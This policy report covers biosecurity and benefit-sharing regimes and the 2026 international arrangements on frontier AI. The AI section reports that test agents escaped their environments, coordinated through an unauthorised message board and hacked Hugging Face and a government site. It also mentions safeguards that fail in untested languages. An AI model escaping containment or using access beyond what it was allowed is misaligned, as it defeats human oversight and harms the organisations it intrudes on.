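In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. They included two Nobel laureates and some researchers who had hoped to build mirror cells. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack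 it. In the worst case, it would spread widely and irreversibly.

The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large, deliberate effort. They recommended that funders refuse to support efforts to create them and that chemists continue working on mirror molecules for medicine. Their evidence is indirect, because the only decisive experiment would be to make the organism.

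Other scientists have mostly agreed that a mirror organism should not be made, but they disagree about which research leading towards one should stop. In February 2025 many participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary endorsed the warning, and further conferences followed that year in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells, though its advice binds no government. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, replied in *Nature* that the danger is remote and that broad limits could block useful research. The difficult case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

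Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so technical difficulty is the only restraint at present. The warning is still well timed, because hardly any careers or profits depend on mirror cells yet. Scientists can give them up with little loss, which may not be true in fifteen years. By contrast, the biologists of 1974 acted when the experiments were already possible, and most of those concerned with CFCs acted after the damage had begun.

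### Checking orders for DNA

Scientists' restraint does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, so governments have looked for points at which somebody could notice an attempt. One is the trade in made-to-order DNA. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. An order for DNA is much easier to monitor than an idea, and Vermeer finds that effective rules for a technology tend to focus on physical things that somebody can monitor.

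In 2009 several leading suppliers of synthetic DNA agreed to screen customers and orders in a common way. Their consortium says its members make up about 80 per cent of the world market. The remaining suppliers may not screen at all. Companies therefore face the same kind of prisoners' dilemma as states, because screening costs money and a firm that does it risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

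No treaty requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Governments began with voluntary guidance, the United States in 2010 and Britain in 2024. In April 2024 the American government told scientists with federal grants that they would soon have to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to replace that policy with a stricter one within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the EU.

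It is hard to say how much screening has prevented. Suppliers rarely publish the orders they refuse, most suspicious orders turn out to be innocent, and people who expect to be checked may never place an order. Making a dangerous virus from its DNA still takes considerable skill, and that difficulty has probably prevented more than screening has so far. Several firms that already screen have asked for compulsory rules, which would also bind their cheaper competitors.

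## Have the benefits of biotechnology been shared between countries?

Rules against dangerous biology do not help people get insulin or vaccines they cannot afford. Governments have tried to deal with that separately, mostly through agreements in which one country provides a plant, a microbe or a virus, and whoever profits from it gives something back. Several of these agreements specify what must be given back, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, so it is easier to check whether that has happened.

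### Permission in return for a share

Until the 1990s most governments treated wild plants and microbes as the common heritage of humankind, free for anyone to collect, but a company could patent the medicine it made from them. In the early 1960s the American company Eli Lilly sold two cancer drugs made from the rosy periwinkle, a flower from Madagascar. Madagascar received nothing, though it isn't obvious which country Lilly should have paid. The plant had long since spread through the tropics, and researchers studied it because people in Jamaica and the Philippines used it against diabetes.

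The Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, recognises each state's sovereign right over its genetic resources, meaning the useful hereditary material in its plants, animals and microbes. Its 2010 supplement, the Nagoya Protocol, sets out how others can use these resources and share the benefits. Suppose a Danish company wants to look for useful enzymes in bacteria from a Kenyan lake. It first asks for permission from Kenya and from any local community that has rights over the lake. It then signs a contract that fixes what it will give in return, such as royalties, training or joint research. Kenya issues a permit, and Denmark has to check that companies on its territory obtained their samples legally. The protocol doesn't set a rate, so the terms of each contract depend on how well the two sides bargain.

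More than 140 parties have joined the protocol. The United States, which has the world's largest biotechnology industry, has joined neither agreement.

The sums shared have mostly been small. In a much-admired 1991 deal, the drug company Merck paid a Costa Rican institute a little over a million dollars for samples and promised royalties on any resulting drug, but none reached the market. South Africa has done better with rooibos tea. Under a 2019 agreement, the industry pays the Khoi and San peoples, who first used the plant, 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000). Rooibos was already profitable when the parties negotiated, whereas Merck was paying for a small chance of a discovery.

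### Sequence data and the Cali Fund

The Nagoya Protocol works best when a company needs a physical sample, but companies often no longer need one. Once a scientist has read an organism's DNA and put the result, called digital sequence information, in an online database, anyone can download it. On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus. Within two days, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled the design of their vaccine without having handled the virus.

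A contract for the original sample can also cover the data. If it doesn't, or if the database doesn't record where the sample came from, the link between the data and its source is lost, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). Only 16 per cent of the sequences in the three main public databases give a country of origin. Users downloaded data from these databases 34 million times a year and could do so anonymously.

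Governments therefore gave up on tracing each sequence and set up the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. It asks for money from large companies in industries that use sequence data, such as medicines, cosmetics and plant breeding. According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), a company should pay if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

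The two rates produce the same contribution for a company whose profit is a tenth of its revenue. A company with a higher profit margin pays less if it chooses the revenue rate. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target* (2026) reports a calculation by Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results. Their profits were about $161 billion, so the contribution would have been less than 0.5% of profit.

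None of them has paid. By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588, all from five small companies, although its designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. A London School of Economics study counted 21,690 companies that might owe money and estimated that they could contribute $3.65 billion a year, or $929 million if participation was patchy. In 2025 the fund could not afford its own secretariat and borrowed staff from the biodiversity convention.

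Payment to the UN biodiversity fund is voluntary, and a company that pays gains little advantage over competitors that don't, according to Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* Another adviser says in the article that no country has a law to encourage contributions or is even discussing one. The proposed fund for AI capacity in poorer countries could also struggle to raise money if it depends on voluntary contributions.

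Companies also reasonably fear paying twice. Brazil, India and South Africa charge for access under their own laws, and Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* warned that a payment to the Cali Fund might not satisfy those laws. Governments haven't agreed on what counts as sequence data, and some would include proteins and other molecules. The drug industry's association objects that not every medicine relies on such data, and the objection is fair because the suggested rate applies to a company's entire revenue. But charging exactly for each use would require records that the databases don't keep.

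Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised a lack of transparency in how the fund was set up. At the biodiversity summit in Armenia that October, governments could not agree on who should pay or how to distribute the money, and they postponed the decisions until 2028.

### Indonesia's influenza viruses

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples of the virus. Since 1952 a network of laboratories under the World Health Organization (WHO) has collected samples from around the world and passed them on to manufacturers. For decades countries sent their samples without asking for anything in return.

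In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. The government had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without its permission. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, objected that her country was giving away the raw material for a vaccine it probably couldn't afford. Indonesia would also have had to wait for doses, because richer countries had already reserved most of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccine.

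In 2008 the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett condemned Indonesia's policy of withholding virus samples as a danger to everyone, including Indonesians. Without the samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus was starting to spread easily between people, or whether existing vaccines still matched it. Holbrooke and Garrett were right about the danger, but it also gave Indonesia leverage. Poorer countries had asked for vaccine before, with little result.

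The swine flu pandemic of 2009 supported Supari's prediction that poorer countries would have to wait longer for vaccines. Rich countries had contracts for most of the vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but most arrived in 2010, after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, countries share influenza viruses with pandemic potential in return for two kinds of benefit.

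- *Money now.* Companies that use the network together pay WHO $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments negotiated the deal. WHO spends most of it on laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries and keeps some for emergencies.
- *Vaccine later.* A manufacturer that wants the viruses signs a contract with WHO. It chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the line, or reserving that share at an affordable price.

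Influenza companies have paid well over $200 million since 2012. At the agreed rate, they owe as much every three and a half hours as the Cali Fund has ever collected. This gap is partly because there are only a few dozen influenza companies, they need new viruses regularly, and WHO knows who they are. By contrast, a company that downloads a genetic sequence anonymously needs nothing further from anyone.

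WHO's contracts should also give it several hundred million doses in a pandemic. Nobody knows whether they would, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A government with a vaccine factory on its territory might block the export of doses despite the company's contract with WHO. The framework also covers only influenza, so it gave nobody a claim to a vaccine when a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

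### COVAX

WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. Countries would pool their money to buy many different vaccines, so that no country depended on a single one that might fail. Donors would pay for the doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to cover a fifth of the people in each participating country.

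COVAX had delivered a little over 900 million doses by the end of 2021, and reached nearly 2 billion only when it closed at the end of 2023. The delay mattered more than the total. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020. The first COVAX shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, and low-income countries such as Rwanda and Malawi got theirs in early March. Deliveries then almost stopped. About 1 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a dose by the middle of 2021, and fewer than one in ten had by the end of the year.

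Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had fully vaccinated a fifth of its people by the end of 2021. The estimate comes from a model, and deaths in many of those countries were poorly recorded.

The simplest explanation is that COVAX ordered vaccines later than rich countries did. By September 2020 rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's people had reserved about half of the doses that the leading companies expected to make, according to the charity Oxfam. The American vaccine programme had nearly $10 billion to spend in the spring of 2020, while COVAX had raised only $2.4 billion for poorer countries by the end of the year. Rich governments gave money to COVAX but also competed with it for doses.

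COVAX also relied too much on one manufacturer. It expected most of its early doses from the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government stopped exports, which resumed only in November. This was partly bad luck, but COVAX might have spread the risk if it had received more money earlier.

India and South Africa blamed patents, and in October 2020 they asked the World Trade Organization to suspend them for the pandemic. Patents probably mattered less in 2021 than practical knowledge. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but no other company was soon selling copies of its vaccine. The South African company Afrigen reproduced the vaccine without Moderna's help by early 2022, but only at laboratory scale. A company willing to teach others how to make its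 vaccine could have saved them a good deal of time.

Weak health systems and reluctance to be vaccinated explain more of the shortfall in COVID-19 vaccination in poorer countries after 2021 than in 2021 itself. In December 2021 alone, these countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were about to expire. Clinics could have used more of them if donors had sent them earlier and on a regular schedule. By 2022, vaccine supply had overtaken demand.

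COVAX still provided about three quarters of the COVID-19 vaccines that low-income countries received. Without it, the poorest countries would have had to negotiate alone or wait for donations. Its main failure was that it did not change which countries got vaccines first, and it had no legal power to do so.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to avoid a repetition. The United States had announced that it would leave WHO and took no part in the final deal. Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System, which extends the influenza bargain to other germs that could cause a pandemic. Countries are to share samples and sequences quickly and, "on an equal footing", receive a share of what companies make from them.

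In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It would donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, WHO would have received

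11 billion × 0.20 = 2.2 billion doses,

at least 1.1 billion of them free. That is more than twice what COVAX delivered that year, and the doses would have started to arrive as soon as production did. If companies making only half of the world's vaccine had joined, the total would have been 1.1 billion, still more than COVAX managed.

However, the agreement would not have prevented India's export ban, because its members only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. Technology transfer was the last dispute to be settled, according to the Graduate Institute's Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", so companies can refuse to share their know-how.

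The system doesn't exist yet. Governments left its details to an annex and are still arguing about when a company has to sign a contract. African countries want companies to sign contracts before they see the data, and want regional bodies to keep control of it. The European Union's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach". At the talks in September 2026, Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

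Richer countries also want users to be able to read the sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access lets researchers start work at once, but it would take away much of a company's reason to sign. The negotiators must still decide whether to leave influenza out because it already has its own framework (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

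Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the World Health Assembly of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a finished text, though negotiators reported significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is ready, and CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes that the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

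### Is the exchange worth its cost?

Supporters of these duties say people who contribute to a discovery deserve some of the gain. In 2021 a South African factory bottled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and some of the doses went to Europe, although Europe had far more vaccine than South Africa. Most people would probably call that unfair even if every contract allowed it.

Countries may also stop cooperating if they expect to lose by it. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa quickly reported a new coronavirus variant, Omicron, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. The warning helped the rest of the world, but the region lost a tourist season to the restrictions. A guaranteed share of vaccines would give a government some reason to report the next outbreak promptly.

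Critics reply that permits and contracts slow science. In 2018 the Indian entomologist Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues complained in *Science* that access rules had made it hard for biologists to collect specimens, even for non-commercial research. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, Brazilian law made it difficult to send virus samples abroad, and some foreign laboratories had to work with older strains. Both examples involve case-by-case permission. Standard contracts signed before an outbreak, as with influenza, should cause much less delay, though having to register before reading a sequence would still take some time.

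The complaint that the exchange raises little money is mostly true of plants and microbes. It is much less true of influenza, where companies have paid every year and may one day owe vaccine worth far more than those payments.

Countries can also share the benefits of biotechnology without any exchange. The first vaccine made with recombinant DNA, against hepatitis B, went on sale in 1986 at a price poor countries could not afford. South Korean and Indian firms later learned to make it for about a dollar a dose or less, and from 2000 Gavi helped the poorest countries buy it. More than four in five of the world's infants now receive the full course. Competition and donors' money achieved this coverage without any contract over who had supplied the virus. But many African children waited some twenty years for the vaccine, far longer than a pandemic would last.

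## What are the international arrangements for AI meant to secure?

On AI, governments still disagree about what there is to share, what needs controlling and who should do it. No worldwide treaty covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Between July and November 2026, governments held the first UN forum on AI and issued several joint appeals, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents. The UN secretary-general also asked governments for a common risk framework within a year. Most of these initiatives promise both human control and shared benefits, but none lets an international body stop a company from training or releasing a model.

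### Agents that left their test environments

Much of the urgency came from accidents with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's test environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government site for health statistics.

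A later Australian review found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Anthropic, a rival developer, said its own systems had entered other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access.

The known damage from these accidents was limited, and they are weak evidence of how systems with much greater capabilities would behave. But they all happened during testing, before any customer had the systems. Most of the rules governments are now discussing would require testing before release, and such rules do little about accidents during the tests.

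### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits but don't tell governments what to do. This is the lowest rung on the ladder of tools at the start of this report. The United States still objected to the panel, and voted against its members when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

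In its preliminary report in July, the panel warned about harm to users' mental health, destructive uses of AI and the difficulty of controlling the technology, according to Associated Press' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). UN secretary-general António Guterres described its main finding as "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", as quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The panel has since published shorter briefs, including one on languages, because models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developer never tested.

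The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening, lists the Dialogue's joint secretariat as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the successor of the telegraph union of 1865), UNESCO and the UN's technology envoy. It brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners, but it can't make rules.

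Guterres says that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before. That is probably the best argument for the Dialogue, since a small country has little chance to object to a rule it hears about only after the rule is made. He also announced several projects at the meeting. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a fund, a network for training, a pledge on children's safety and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. Three of the four are mainly about service to humanity.

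This work has mostly left out military AI. When the Assembly launched the Dialogue in September 2025, delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects and left its military effects to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

### Two declarations with different signatories

In February 2026, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI that required little of them. They were among 86 countries that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI at a summit in New Delhi and said that AI would fulfil its promise only if humanity shared the benefits. AFP's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* notes that the declaration listed voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI.

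Neither country signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The text, on the President of Finland's website, contains three requests.

- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should agree on common standards, tell each other about serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
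- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions, for example the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The Call doesn't specify where the thresholds would lie, who would test models against them or what the assembled states could then do. Scholars have proposed much more detailed designs for such an institution, but the signatories have not committed to any of them.

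The first 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 states, plus the president of the European Commission. The states included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not France, Britain, India or Japan. By 20 November the Call had the support of 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

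Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and their location matters more than the number of signatories. The 32 states still have some leverage because they include rich markets and the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but the Call does not propose using this leverage.

Five days after the Call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was added to one. Balakrishnan cited the ITU as an example for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, and suggested starting with comparable tests and incident reports.

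Fifty-eight legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting the idea by 23 November. Biometric Update points out that the proposal leaves open whether countries would have to accept each other's evaluations of models, as governments mostly do with aircraft certificates, and whether an international body or national governments would enforce the rules.

### The Security Council hears two opposite positions

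On 23 September, France raised frontier AI at the UN Security Council, in the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry.

The heads of two leading AI developers asked for rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (quoted in Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and adopt common testing standards. Both said that no single company or country should hold all of AI's power. The warnings deserve some weight because their companies would have to obey such rules,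 but established firms can also gain from rules that smaller competitors find expensive.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He did not object to international discussion as long as it did not lead to global governance. In his view, each nation's elected representatives should regulate AI for their own people, and American companies would sell the technology to allies so that those countries could share its benefits. He had taken the same position at the UN Security Council a year earlier and again in New Delhi, where he argued that countries could not prosper from AI under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).

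China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked for a global governance system as soon as possible, based on consensus and backed by technical standards and emergency plans, according to the Russian outlet CNews. etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that he called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. China accepts international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

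China gives up little by taking this position while the United States is refusing. A system based on consensus would also give Beijing a veto over every rule. At another Council debate in November, Fu defended every country's right to use technology peacefully and criticised technological barriers, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad News. That principle suits China, because the barriers that hurt it most are American controls on AI chips. A better test of China's intentions would be whether it lets foreign evaluators examine its most capable models, which the United States has not offered to do either.

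The Council adopted no controls, and it could not have imposed any on the two leading AI powers, because each has a veto.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The day after the Council met, Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit. He and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry called it "AI" in its own account (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

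The accidents of 2026 show how such a channel could help. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and enters the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for the start of an attack. The US government could call to explain that it was an accident and that the company had shut the agent down.

But Washington can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI said in its August incident report that it had discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. That would be a long delay for a government that believed it was under attack. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, even though a real attacker could give the same one.

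Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, which might be an intrusion by an agent, the theft of a model or a crash in the financial markets. They have not said who would answer at each end, how quickly a government would have to report, or whether companies must tell their governments in time. The Chinese and American statements do not require anyone to change how they build AI.

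Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed on keeping humans involved when armed forces use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader but vaguer than an understanding of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

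The word "major" could exclude most of the killing that autonomous weapons do. Borenstein and Peltz quote a researcher, Kentaro Toyama, as saying that a Russian drone, apparently using AI, chose a target by itself in August and killed three Ukrainians. An attack by one drone would not count as a major operation. "Involved" is just as vague, because it could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a list of two hundred in a minute. No one has announced a way to check compliance, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a person or a program had made a decision.

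The understanding also does not restrict the race itself. Bessent said it would not affect the competition for supremacy, and four days before he spoke his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Governments are no closer to a wider agreement on autonomous weapons, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended their talks in Geneva to 2028.

### Promises from companies

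On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* describes it as a voluntary code of conduct. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

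Although the accord is American rather than international, it covers several of the companies that the Call for Control could only address from abroad. Outside auditors may find problems that a company has missed or hidden, but the company still decides what to do about them.

President Macron of France tried to bind companies and governments with a single text. On 9 November, about 50 participants agreed on the Paris Call for AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the seven companies present.

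ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish the known risks of their systems, give qualified independent evaluators access and build in ways to interrupt a model. Governments promised to give whistleblowers a confidential channel and clarify who pays when AI does large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Together, they promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared database and improve early warnings of serious incidents.

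The Paris Call is the most specific of the joint appeals, and liability across borders is a useful addition. A developer that expects to pay for damage in Barbados or Australia has a reason to prevent it, whatever its own government requires. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market. If the governments of large markets required this, the Paris Call would start to resemble the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries outside it. So far no government has adopted such a condition.

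### Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Guterres gave governments a year to draw up a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic rules on transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't afford to apply it.

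The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Each country would use it to build its own safety system. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres hopes for assessments and terms that countries can compare, rather than one model for every country. This makes the framework easier for governments to accept, but they could then apply very little of it.

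Poorer countries would need help even to use it. Gill said high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. The summit therefore asked governments, companies and charities to pay for shared regional pools of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Guterres also wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with about three billion dollars in initial pledges.

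A rough calculation shows why pooling makes sense. If the fund raised the full amount and divided it equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, each would receive

$3,000 million / 134 = $22.4 million.

Suppose that a chip costs $40,000, including its share of servers and cables. A country that spent everything on chips could buy 560 of them, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Ten countries together could buy 5,600 and keep them in use around the clock. That would be far too few to compete with the leading developers, who use tens or hundreds of thousands, but enough to run models for hospitals and schools and to test foreign models in local languages.

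The AI fund's weakness is its financing. Berliner Zeitung reports that the hosts' declaration names no donors and contains no firm financial promises. Nobody has yet said that they will contribute. The Cali Fund, which also relies on voluntary contributions, has collected almost nothing. The AI fund may do better, because governments and foundations give more readily than companies do to a fund that earns them nothing.

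The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, though the United States was due to send a senior diplomat and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year deadline.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Britain intends to make AI a central subject of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants a single set of global safety standards. The United States, a G20 member, has told the Security Council that it opposes new global structures.

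### The provisions by aim

| | Control of the trajectory | Service to humanity | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN panel and Dialogue** | Common account of the risks | A voice for every country, training | Advice and discussion |
| **Call for Control** | Tests before release, incident reports, possible verification | Expertise and evaluation in every region | Political appeal |
| **US-China understandings** | Incident channel, humans in major military decisions | Dialogue covers benefits too | The two leaders' word |
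| **White House Accord** | Internal controls, outside auditors | No main provision | Voluntary |
| **Paris Call** | Independent tests, ways to interrupt models | Clearer liability for harm across borders | Voluntary |
| **Bridgetown** | Risk framework within a year | Fund, shared chips, tests in local languages | Political appeal |

The provisions on control are mostly ways to find out whether a system is dangerous, such as tests, audits, incident reports and hotlines. Control also requires the power to act on that knowledge, which the texts do very little to provide. The Paris Call's promise to build in ways to interrupt a model comes closest, but it leaves the developer in charge of using them.

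The provisions on service, which are about access, have a different gap. There is an estimate of their initial cost, but nobody has agreed to pay it. The influenza framework gives WHO a claim on part of each manufacturer's pandemic vaccine, but none of the AI arrangements gives poorer countries a similar claim on part of the profits.

The strongest use of control over AI in 2026 came from a single government. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Governments can therefore stop a frontier model quickly if its owner is within their jurisdiction. Other countries' governments had no say when their users lost the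 service, and they would have had none if the American government had decided to leave a dangerous model running.

### Who should control what?

Guterres fears that people will lose control to machines. He insists that humanity must keep control of its own world, and that models must not develop faster than people's ability to make them safe. He also fears that a few people will gain control over everyone else. In Bridgetown he described AI as "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and individuals.

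The fear of a system that nobody can control and the fear of concentrated power can call for different remedies. Having only a few developers may help with the first, since inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but it concentrates power in those developers. Independent evaluation helps with both, which may be why nearly every text includes it.

Guterres believes that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world belongs to it, but he admits that its institutions, designed after the Second World War, are not equipped for the task. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, judged that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" but still involved. Its legitimacy is also a problem, because a UN body represents governments, including many that want to use AI to watch their own citizens. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, therefore wants global citizens'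 assemblies on AI and a parliamentary assembly at the UN. Neither exists, and it isn't clear how either could make a company or a great power obey.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch sees a loss of control over companies, not over a technology, and wants governments to enforce existing laws. He thinks the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their firms faced fines in the billions (cash.ch).

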